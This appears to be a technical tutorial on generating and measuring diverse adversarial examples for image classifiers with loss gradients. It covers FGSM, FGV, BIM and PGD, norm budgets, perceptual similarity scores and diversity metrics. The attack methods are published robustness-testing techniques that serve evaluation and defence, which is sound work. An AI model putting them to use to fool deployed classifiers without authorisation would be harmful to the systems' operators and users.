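# Generating Many Different Adversarial Examples from One Input with Loss Gradients

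## How a loss gradient produces an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input with a small added change, called a perturbation, that makes a model give a wrong answer, although a person would still classify the input correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces attacks of this kind on spam filters to 2004, and credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to construct adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients.

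Adversarial examples matter both because attackers can use them and because they are useful for testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) considers a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a search aimed at failures might find one. Gradients give that search a direction. Most gradient-based methods return one altered image per original, though the same gradients can lead to many.

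### From class scores to a gradient on the pixels

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for panda, gibbon and bear become 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If the correct class is panda, the loss in this example is about 0.41, and it would rise to 2.3 if the panda's probability fell to 10%.

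During training, backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, backwards from the loss, to find how fast the loss changes with each weight. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The same calculation can continue past the first layer's weights to the input pixels, to find how fast the loss changes with each pixel. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure in which the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss.

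The result is the loss gradient, here

$$g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. It has one entry per pixel value. A large positive entry means that brightening that pixel raises the loss quickly, a negative entry means that darkening it does, and an entry near zero means that the pixel hardly matters. Computing $g$ takes one backpropagation pass. It also takes white-box access, that is, full knowledge of the model and its weights.

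### Norms and the budget

Without a limit on the perturbation $\delta$, the task is trivial because the attacker could substitute a different picture. The limit is called the budget, $\epsilon$, and it caps the size of $\delta$ as measured by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An L-infinity budget lets every pixel change a little, while an L2 budget lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest barely change.

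In high dimensions, a small change to each value can add up to a large L2 length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) calculates that changing each by 3/255, a barely visible amount, gives an L2 length of nearly 5. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and the pixel scale to interpret a budget.

Any budget rests on the assumption that a change within it cannot alter what the picture shows. This assumption fails if the budget is too large. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier should be expected to identify the original image.

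### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The attacker wants the $\delta$ within the budget that raises $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ the most. For a neural network no formula gives the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which is accurate close enough to $x$:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The first term is fixed, so only the sum matters, and under an L-infinity budget each pixel can be settled separately. Pixel $i$ contributes $g_i\delta_i$, with $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. The contribution is largest when $\delta_i$ goes all the way to the limit in the direction of $g_i$'s sign, where it equals $\epsilon|g_i|$. Doing this for every pixel gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

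$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. If the gradient has $n$ entries with average absolute value $m$, the rise is $\epsilon m n$. Tiny changes are therefore enough to produce an adversarial example, because the rise grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

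With an L2 budget the pixels share one allowance, and the best step follows the gradient itself. Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives it from the Cauchy inequality: the sum $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and reaches it only when they point the same way. Hence

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

the gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$. As no sign function remains, some papers, among them *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023), call this version the fast gradient method.

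FGSM and a step along the gradient each give the largest predicted rise in loss only under their own norm, as a gradient with three entries shows. Let $g = (0.5, -0.1, 0.02)$ and let each pixel move by at most 0.1. FGSM returns $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, with a predicted rise of 0.062. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient entry is 25 times smaller. This perturbation has an L2 length of 0.173. A step of the same length along the gradient is roughly $(0.170, -0.034, 0.007)$, with a predicted rise of 0.088, but it moves the first pixel past the 0.1 limit.

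For logistic regression, a model with two classes and a single layer of weights, FGSM finds the true worst case, because the loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM versions with $\epsilon = 0.25$. With the same $\epsilon$, a network with several layers misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this directly and found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works on many networks, because the linear estimate only has to give a direction that increases the loss. But a single long step in that direction can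 miss nearby images with much higher loss.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

The remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient $g$ at the new point, and repeat. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM). Starting from the original image, each step adds $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size, then clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range of brightness. Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For $\epsilon = 16$ they took 20 steps, four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the allowed region.

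Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the same loop in more general terms:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under L-infinity, the projection is the same as BIM's clipping. Under L2, the loop steps along the normalised gradient, then scales down the whole perturbation if its L2 norm exceeds the budget. *SDM* (2026) still describes the procedure this way. The attack is called "descent" by convention, because it descends on the negative of the loss. With one step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image, the L-infinity loop reduces to FGSM.

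Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard tool and changed its starting point to a random place inside the budget. They kept the gradient sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.

### Measuring attacks and defending against them

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks, trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty, so measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Because an untried attack might succeed where these failed, the measured figure is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst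 perturbations the budget allows.

All the attacks so far are untargeted, meaning that they succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong class and needs only a small change to the method. The attacker computes the loss for the chosen label and takes gradient steps on the input to reduce it, which raises the model's probability for that label.

Adversarial examples often transfer: an image made to fool one model also fools another. But an attack's success rate on the first model is a poor predictor of its success rate on the second. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made adversarial images against the classifier Inception-v3 and tested them on a related classifier, Inception-v4. Images made with FGSM fooled Inception-v3 64.6% of the time and Inception-v4 23.5% of the time.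 With the iterative version, the rates were 99.9% and 14.8%. Xie and colleagues attributed the lower transfer rate to overfitting, because many small steps tune the perturbation to the peculiarities of one network.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. According to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), it can be deliberate or accidental, and it arises when gradients vanish, become too small to use or are obscured by noise. Masking can make robustness measurements badly wrong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) ran four attacks on a large collection of defended models. In the worst case, one of the four, a PGD variant using cross-entropy, gave a robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best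 attack did.

The main defence, adversarial training, trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

in which the attack looks for the worst $\delta$ within the budget and training then adjusts the weights against it. It costs ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images reaches 95.2% when it trains on clean images alone.

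### One example returned, many left behind

FGSM is deterministic, so the same model, image, label and budget always produce the same adversarial example. BIM, which starts from the original image, is also deterministic. But the derivation implies that many other perturbations should work nearly as well. Flipping the sign of the change at pixel $i$ lowers the predicted rise in loss by only $2\epsilon|g_i|$. In the three-pixel example, flipping the third pixel's change lowers the predicted rise of 0.062 by 0.004. A real image has thousands of pixels with small gradient entries, and flipping the changes at different small subsets of them gives an enormous number of such perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues give a broader condition, that a direction needs only a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough $\epsilon$.

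Most of those variants would be near-copies of one another. Mądry and colleagues found more varied examples by running PGD from many random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at local maxima of the loss, where no small move raises it further. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, with angles close to 90° between them. Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation of the loss there does not account for every adversarial example within the budget. Finding different examples does not always require a long search. The fast gradient value method and the hot/cold method produce more examples in single steps, the first by keeping the sizes of the gradient's components and the second by aiming at each wrong class.

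Attacks have tended to discard this variety. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a common way to perform an untargeted attack, which is to run several targeted attacks and keep only the smallest perturbation. This is sensible for someone who needs a single convincing failure.

An evaluator, by contrast, counts an image as robust only if every attempt on it fails, and repeated attempts can succeed where a single run fails. On a network trained to resist attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy after one 40-step run and 90.4% after twenty runs from different starts. The distant maxima they found had very similar loss values, but small differences between runs decide the outcome when an image is close to being misclassified. Making a single run longer does not replace restarts. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model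 Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), 100 steps from a single start lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while an outside check with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That check used only 1,000 images, so a point or two of the difference could be chance.

When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to what the researchers called "a very restricted set of adversarial examples" and showed no robustness to PGD. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that FGSM training can also collapse into gradient masking, which makes the model appear robust to the attack it was trained on. Training on more examples per image might prevent these failures, but the examples need not all be generated at once. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a training batch, because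 each image gets a new random start whenever it is reused.

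## Deciding which examples are valid and which are different

Before searching for adversarial examples to count, one must decide which outputs are valid and when two valid outputs count as different. Loose rules inflate the count. A generous perturbation budget lets in images that a person would also misread. If any difference between outputs is enough, flipping the perturbation at one unimportant pixel counts as a new example, even though the two are essentially the same.

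### The conditions for a valid example

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions for successful attacks that recolour or redraw an image without a norm limit. The original image must have exactly one correct label, and the model must predict it. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image unchanged, or by changing the model's prediction from one correct label to another. People must give the changed image the same label as the original, and the model must give it a different one. People must also rate the changed images about as natural as real ones, within a stated tolerance.

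Checking the model's label takes a fraction of a second, but finding out what people see is much slower. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a proper study at about £215 per attack. Most researchers therefore replace the human judgement with a number computed from the two images.

### What a norm budget accepts and rejects

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm. A norm is quick to compute, always gives the same result for the same perturbation, and can be kept within a limit by clipping. But it is a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Some perturbations with a small norm are obvious, and some with a large norm are hard to see.

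If a photograph has a sharp edge between black (0) and white (1), shifting it sideways by one pixel flips the pixels beside the edge from one to the other, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. Under a typical budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the shifted picture is invalid, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. In an experiment in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), a one-pixel shift changed none of the participants' judgements about which of two images looked closer to a reference.

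A norm limit can also allow invalid examples. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes an attacker who erases a few important edges, a change that has a small norm but can alter what people see. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows two altered versions of one handwritten digit. Their L2 distances from the original are 2.69 and 2.67, and their L-infinity distances are 1.0 and 0.99, yet one is easy to read and the other is unrecognizable.

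### PASS: align the images, then compare their structure

*Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) to assess whether a changed image could plausibly be another view of the same thing. The calculation has an alignment step and a comparison step.

The alignment step looks for a homography, a 3-by-3 matrix $H$ that can shift, rotate, scale or tilt a picture. Write $\psi(\tilde{x},x)$ for the changed image $\tilde{x}$ after this transformation. Subtracting each image's mean and rescaling the result to length 1 turns the original into a vector $u$ and the transformed image into a vector $v$. The best $H$ minimises

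$$\|u - v\|_2.$$

This is equivalent to maximising the correlation between the two images. The subtraction and rescaling prevent uniform changes in brightness or contrast from affecting the alignment. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the alignment routine in the OpenCV software library on greyscale versions of both images, stopping after 100 iterations or at a tolerance of 0.01.

The comparison step uses the structural similarity index, SSIM, an older measure of image quality. Around each pixel it takes an 11-by-11 window, weighted towards the centre, and computes three terms:

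$$L = \frac{k_1 + 2\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{k_1 + \bar{p}^2 + \bar{q}^2}, \quad C = \frac{k_2 + 2 s_p s_q}{k_2 + s_p^2 + s_q^2}, \quad S = \frac{k_3 + s_{pq}}{k_3 + s_p s_q}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two windows, $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ their mean brightness, $s_p$ and $s_q$ their standard deviations and $s_{pq}$ their covariance. The small constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ prevent division by zero. $L$ compares brightness and $C$ compares contrast. $S$ is essentially a correlation, and it is high when light and dark fall in the same places. SSIM multiplies the three terms in each window and averages the products over the image. Then

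$$\mathrm{PASS}(\tilde{x},x) = \mathrm{SSIM}(\psi(\tilde{x},x),\,x),$$

with 1 for a perfect match. In the case of the shifted photograph, the alignment step moves the picture back by one pixel before any comparison takes place, so the score stays close to 1.

The structure term also makes PASS sensitive to the location of noise. If an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between the old and new windows is still 0.99. In a nearly flat window with a standard deviation of 0.01, the correlation drops to 0.32, although the constants in the structure term reduce the drop. FGSM changes flat background as much as the rest of the image, which probably explains why PASS and the L-infinity norm can rank attacks in opposite orders. On MNIST, Rozsa and colleagues found that FGSM examples had noticeably smaller L-infinity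 distances than those of the fast gradient value method, but significantly lower PASS.

PASS has a weakness too, because its formula doesn't penalize large transformations. In principle, a 6 turned upside down into a 9 could align perfectly with the original and score close to 1. This hardly matters for attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which add noise without moving anything, so the alignment should change little and PASS should be close to plain SSIM.

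### Why the PASS threshold varies

Rozsa and colleagues count a misclassified image as adversarial if its PASS is at least $\tau$, a cutoff that depends on the network and the dataset. Published scores show why a single cutoff would not suit every case. For one handwritten 9 from MNIST, three adversarial versions scored 0.979, 0.977 and 0.965. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) reports scores between 0.9985 and 0.9999 for attacks on a photograph of a tiger shark, using four ImageNet classifiers. A cutoff of 0.99 would reject all three digits, while 0.95 would accept shark images with far more distortion than an attack needs.

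Part of the difference comes from the size of the perturbations. The digits needed changes of 22 to 24 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the shark needed between 1 and 9. The network matters too. For the shark, a change of 1 was enough for VGG-16, while ResNet-152, a more accurate model, needed 9. MNIST images are also mostly flat background, where noise lowers SSIM the most.

The same group used a PASS cutoff of 0.95 for photographs of faces, in *Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018), and 0.99 for ImageNet training images. The 0.99 cutoff reduced about 300,000 generated images to roughly 250,000. A cutoff can also change which methods appear to work on a given picture. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult generated four images from a goldfish that GoogLeNet recognised, each with a different wrong label. They rejected the "starfish" from FGSM and the "loggerhead turtle" from the fast gradient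 value method for low PASS, while two images from their hot/cold method, a "mud turtle" and a "box turtle", passed.

### Measures that have replaced PASS

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) still reported PASS, alongside a newer measure called learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS runs both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal activations. Its designers tuned the weights on human judgements of similarity. A low LPIPS means a close match, the reverse of PASS. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS instead of a norm as the budget.

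Learned measures are less affected by small shifts than older ones, though they are not immune. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) shifted images by two pixels and tested how well each measure still matched people's judgments of which differences are noticeable. Scores fell by about 18 points for MS-SSIM, a multiscale version of SSIM, by about 7 and 3 points for two versions of LPIPS, and by less than one point for PIM, the measure the paper introduces.

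LPIPS makes it easier to see how a budget affects an image. *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, contains adversarial images at three L-infinity budgets. As the budget grows from 8/255 to 16/255 to 32/255, the mean LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.24 to 0.40, and the mean SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 to 0.47. LPIPS also varies widely within each budget, with a standard deviation of 0.13 at 16/255, so the same budget can distort some images much more than others. *RAID* avoids calling any of the perturbations imperceptible, because low measured distortion does not prove that people cannot see a change.

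LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes a search for small changes that make LPIPS large. Without moving any pixel by more than 0.05, the search raised LPIPS above 0.5 for nearly all the test images, although people would barely see the changes. DreamSim, a more recent learned measure, has the same weakness, according to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). An attack that optimises against one of these measures therefore needs checking with another.

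Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, use nine measures of image quality, including LPIPS, MS-SSIM, DISTS and TOPIQ, because they consider none good enough alone. They also object to comparing attacks at a single budget. At 16/255, the attacks that transfer best to other models leave the most visible speckle, but a stronger attack can reach the same success rate as a weaker one with a smaller budget. When they varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost every measure.

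Even a combination of automatic measures may not match human judgment. Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people on images from six attacks that recolour or redraw pictures. When they combined the automatic measures into one score, the attack that scored best was the one whose images people found most obviously altered. In a separate test of 15 measures that compare a changed image with its original, TOPIQ tracked the ratings most consistently, but its correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.3. These attacks make large changes to colour and texture, so the results may apply less to small gradient perturbations. For those, a sensible routine is to keep the norm budget as a hard limit, screen the outputs with a perceptual measure, and have people look at a sample.

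### Five ways to measure difference

Suppose that $m$ examples of one image have passed the validity test, with perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$. The simplest measure of their variety is the number of distinct wrong labels. Four methods applied to the handwritten 9 gave the labels 4, 4, 4 and 2, so the count is two. This measure is easy to understand and relates directly to what the model gets wrong, but it is coarse. It cannot exceed the number of classes minus one, it ignores variety among examples with the same label, and the pair "mud turtle" and "box turtle" scores the same as "turtle" and "lorry".

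Geometric measures compare the perturbations themselves. The mean pairwise L2 distance and the mean pairwise cosine similarity are

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\|\delta_i-\delta_j\|_2, \qquad \bar{c} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\delta_i\cdot\delta_j}{\|\delta_i\|_2\,\|\delta_j\|_2}.$$

A larger distance or a lower cosine similarity means more variety. Cosine similarity is 1 for perturbations that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on length, which helps when comparing attacks that ran with different budgets.

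The mean pairwise distance between the examples' logits can also be used to measure how differently the model responds to them. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, point out that varied inputs do not guarantee varied outputs. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attack, random starting points had a mean logit distance of 0.38, compared with 6.41 for starting points chosen to spread the outputs. However, logit distances are not comparable between models, because doubling every weight and bias in a classifier's last layer doubles the distances without changing any predicted label.

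The Diversity Index is for studying a search in progress. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, devised it to compare their attack, which mixes each new gradient with earlier search directions, with a standard variant of PGD. They take the last ten points that the search visited and link any two that lie within a distance $\theta$ of each other. The clustering coefficient $C(\theta)$ then measures how tightly the links bunch together: for each point, it is the share of pairs of neighbours that are also linked to each other, averaged over the points. The index averages the opposite quantity over all thresholds up to $M$, the largest distance between any two allowed points:

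$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M \big(1 - C(\theta)\big)\,d\theta.$$

The index lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the points form clusters. A search that moves around widely can score high and still return only one adversarial example, or none. In an example from Yamamura and colleagues, a search on a simple two-variable function keeps jumping around near a peak and never settles on it. The index is also hard to apply to a handful of finished examples, because the formula for the clustering coefficient divides by zero when a point has fewer than two neighbours. Anyone using it this way has to say how they treat such points.

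### A worked comparison

Three perturbations of a four-pixel image show how the measures can disagree. Let the L-infinity budget be 0.1 and let

$$a=(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1),\quad b=(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1),\quad c=(0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1).$$

The correct class is "cat". The model's logits for cat, dog and bird are (2, 3, 0) for the image made with $a$, (2, 3, 1) for the one made with $b$ and (1, 1, 3) for the one made with $c$, so it labels the first two images "dog" and the third "bird".

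| Pair | L2 distance | Cosine similarity | Logit distance | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | dog, dog |
| b and c | 0.200 | 0.50 | 3.00 | dog, bird |
| a and c | 0.283 | 0.00 | 3.74 | dog, bird |
| Whole set | mean 0.228 | mean 0.33 | mean 2.58 | 2 distinct |

In pixels, $b$ is equally far from $a$ and $c$. In the model's outputs, $b$ is much closer to $a$, and by label count, $a$ and $b$ are the same.

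If the attacker doubles the budget and all three perturbations double in size, the mean distance doubles to about 0.46 while the mean cosine stays at 0.33. A larger distance may therefore reflect only a larger budget, without any new variety. The number of labels might rise or fall, because the model may classify the new images differently.

Distance and cosine are not always separate pieces of evidence. When every pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$, as it does under FGSM before any clipping to the valid brightness range, two perturbations of $n$ pixel values satisfy

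$$\|\delta_i-\delta_j\|_2^2 = 2\epsilon^2 n\,(1-\cos(\delta_i,\delta_j)).$$

For $a$ and $b$ this gives $2 \times 0.01 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 0.04$, the square of 0.2. At a fixed budget, either number determines the other.

### How a set can look more varied than it is

In high dimensions, even random perturbations usually have low cosine similarity. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If two perturbations have random signs at every value, their cosine is the average of 3,072 independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. This average has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{3072}$, about 0.018, so nearly every pair falls between −0.055 and 0.055. A batch of random noise therefore looks diverse by this measure, although random noise within a small budget seldom fools a classifier. The nearly perpendicular perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found are informative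 because each was also a local maximum of the loss.

Noise can also disguise copies of the same successful attack. Suppose that changes to a tenth of the pixels cause the misclassification and have the same signs in every example, while changes to the rest have random signs. The mean cosine similarity between the changes will be about 0.1, so the examples will seem to have little in common. One way to check is to restore pixels to their original values wherever the label stays wrong, then measure the similarity of the remaining changes.

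Averages can hide duplicates as well. If a set of ten examples contains five copies of one perturbation and five copies of its exact opposite, 20 pairs have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of −1. The mean is −0.11, lower than in the worked example, even though the set has only two different perturbations. The distance from each example to its nearest neighbour is zero here, which reveals the duplicates. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) includes a nearest-neighbour measure of this kind for prompts that attack text models.

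The validity test has to come before the diversity measure, because variety among failed attacks is useless. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a set that mixes successful and failed attacks can be. Its attack uses only the label that a model returns, and tries many sign patterns to find one that leads to a chosen wrong class. The paper measures redundancy by the mean cosine of the candidates, which it calls average pairwise cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10, it compares RayS, an older method that uses no information about the target class, with patterns derived from images of that class. RayS looked more varied, with a mean cosine of 0.854 against 0.913 for the most repetitive group of target-based patterns. But only 18.6% of the RayS patterns ever reached the target class, against 38.1% in the repetitive group.

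Variety did help among the target-based patterns. As their mean cosine similarity fell from 0.913 to 0.323, the chance that a set of 200 contained at least one working pattern rose from 73% to 98%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that variety is useful alongside information about the target, but warn that pursuing variety indiscriminately may lose that information.

### What to report

A paper that claims an attack finds many different examples should report the budget (with its norm and pixel scale), any perceptual cutoff, the success rate, and the number of valid examples kept per image. The success rate shows how much the attack discarded. The number kept matters because label counts tend to grow with the size of the set and pairwise averages are undefined for images with fewer than two valid examples. Without these figures, an attack that finds several examples on a few easy images could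 appear more diverse than one that works on nearly all images.

These figures should be accompanied by at least two diversity measures that can rank sets of examples differently. L2 distance and cosine similarity are equivalent when perturbations push every pixel to the limit. A better pair is the mean cosine similarity, reported next to its value for random signs, and the number of distinct wrong labels.

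## One-step methods: gradient signs, gradient values and target classes

A one-step method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it to set a direction, so the attacker only has to choose how far to move. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which gives one direction per image. Using the gradient's values instead gives a second, and targeting each wrong class gives one more per class. The more these directions overlap, the less variety they add.

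### The fast gradient value method

Rozsa and colleagues introduced the fast gradient value method, FGV, in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, because they wanted more variety than FGSM offers. FGV drops the sign function and moves the image along the loss gradient $g$ itself:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + s\,g, \qquad s > 0.$$

The number $s$ sets the size of the step. A pixel whose gradient entry is ten times larger than another's changes ten times as much, whereas FGSM changes both by the same amount. Rozsa and colleagues reasoned that, to raise the loss with little distortion, an attack should concentrate its changes on the pixels that affect the loss most.

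FGV does not bound the size of the perturbation. Yuan and colleagues note in their survey that nothing limits the change at a single pixel, so local differences can be large. To meet an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, an attacker can set $s = \epsilon/\max_i|g_i|$, and to meet an L2 budget, $s = \epsilon/\|g\|_2$. With the L2 setting, FGV is the same as the fast gradient method. Anyone comparing FGV with FGSM has to state which scaling they use, because the choice can reverse the result.

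The step itself is older than its name. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, worked out the best step on the linear approximation of the loss for a whole family of norms. The $L_p$ norm of a perturbation is $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and under a budget of $\epsilon$ in that norm the best step is

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

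As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0, the sizes of the gradient entries stop mattering, and the formula becomes FGSM. At $p=2$ the exponent is 1 and the formula gives FGV. As $p$ approaches 1, the whole perturbation goes to the pixel with the largest gradient entry. Other values of $p$ give directions in between, so FGSM and FGV belong to a continuous family.

### Signs and values on the same gradient

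For the gradient $g = (4, -2, 0.5, 0)$, the sign step with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves the first three pixels by 0.1 each and leaves the fourth unchanged. The table compares the sign step with two gradient-value steps, one scaled to the same largest pixel change and one to the same L2 length. The last column gives the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts.

| Step | Perturbation | Largest change | L2 length | Predicted rise |
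|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.65 |
| Values, same largest change | (0.1, −0.05, 0.0125, 0) | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.51 |
| Values, same L2 length | (0.154, −0.077, 0.019, 0) | 0.154 | 0.173 | 0.78 |

Which step is better depends on the norm. Under the L-infinity budget, the sign step gives the larger predicted rise in loss, 0.65 versus 0.51, because it changes every pixel that affects the loss by the full amount allowed. At equal L2 length, the value step gives the larger rise, 0.78 versus 0.65, but it exceeds the L-infinity limit at the first pixel, as in the earlier three-pixel example. Clipping the change at that pixel to 0.1 reduces the predicted rise to 0.56.

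These rankings are exact only for the linear approximation. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss from each step is within order $\epsilon^2$ of the best possible under that step's norm. Halving a small budget $\epsilon$ therefore cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter.

The two directions are also rather similar. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give the cosine between a gradient and its sign as

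$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2},$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $n$ is the number of entries that are not zero. For the gradient above this is $6.5/(\sqrt{3}\times 4.5)$, or 0.83. The cosine can come close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if one pixel dominates, and it reaches 1 only if all the non-zero entries have the same size. If the entries follow a bell curve, it is about 0.80 however large the image. A Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, gives about 0.71. Two random sign patterns on an image of that size would have a cosine near 0. FGSM and FGV thus usually produce related perturbations, even where the pictures of them look quite different.

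Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, report measurements that fit the arithmetic. They trained small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and attacked them with single steps built from the same gradient. Networks without adversarial training classified 89.3% of clean test digits correctly. The table below shows their accuracy under sign steps and under value steps scaled to an L-infinity budget, and the average size of the changes after clipping to the valid brightness range.

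| Step and budget | Largest change | L2 length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, 4/255 | 0.016 | 0.335 | 80.6% |
| Sign, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.666 | 66.1% |
| Values, 8/255 | 0.029 | 0.163 | 83.8% |
| Values, 16/255 | 0.057 | 0.324 | 76.6% |
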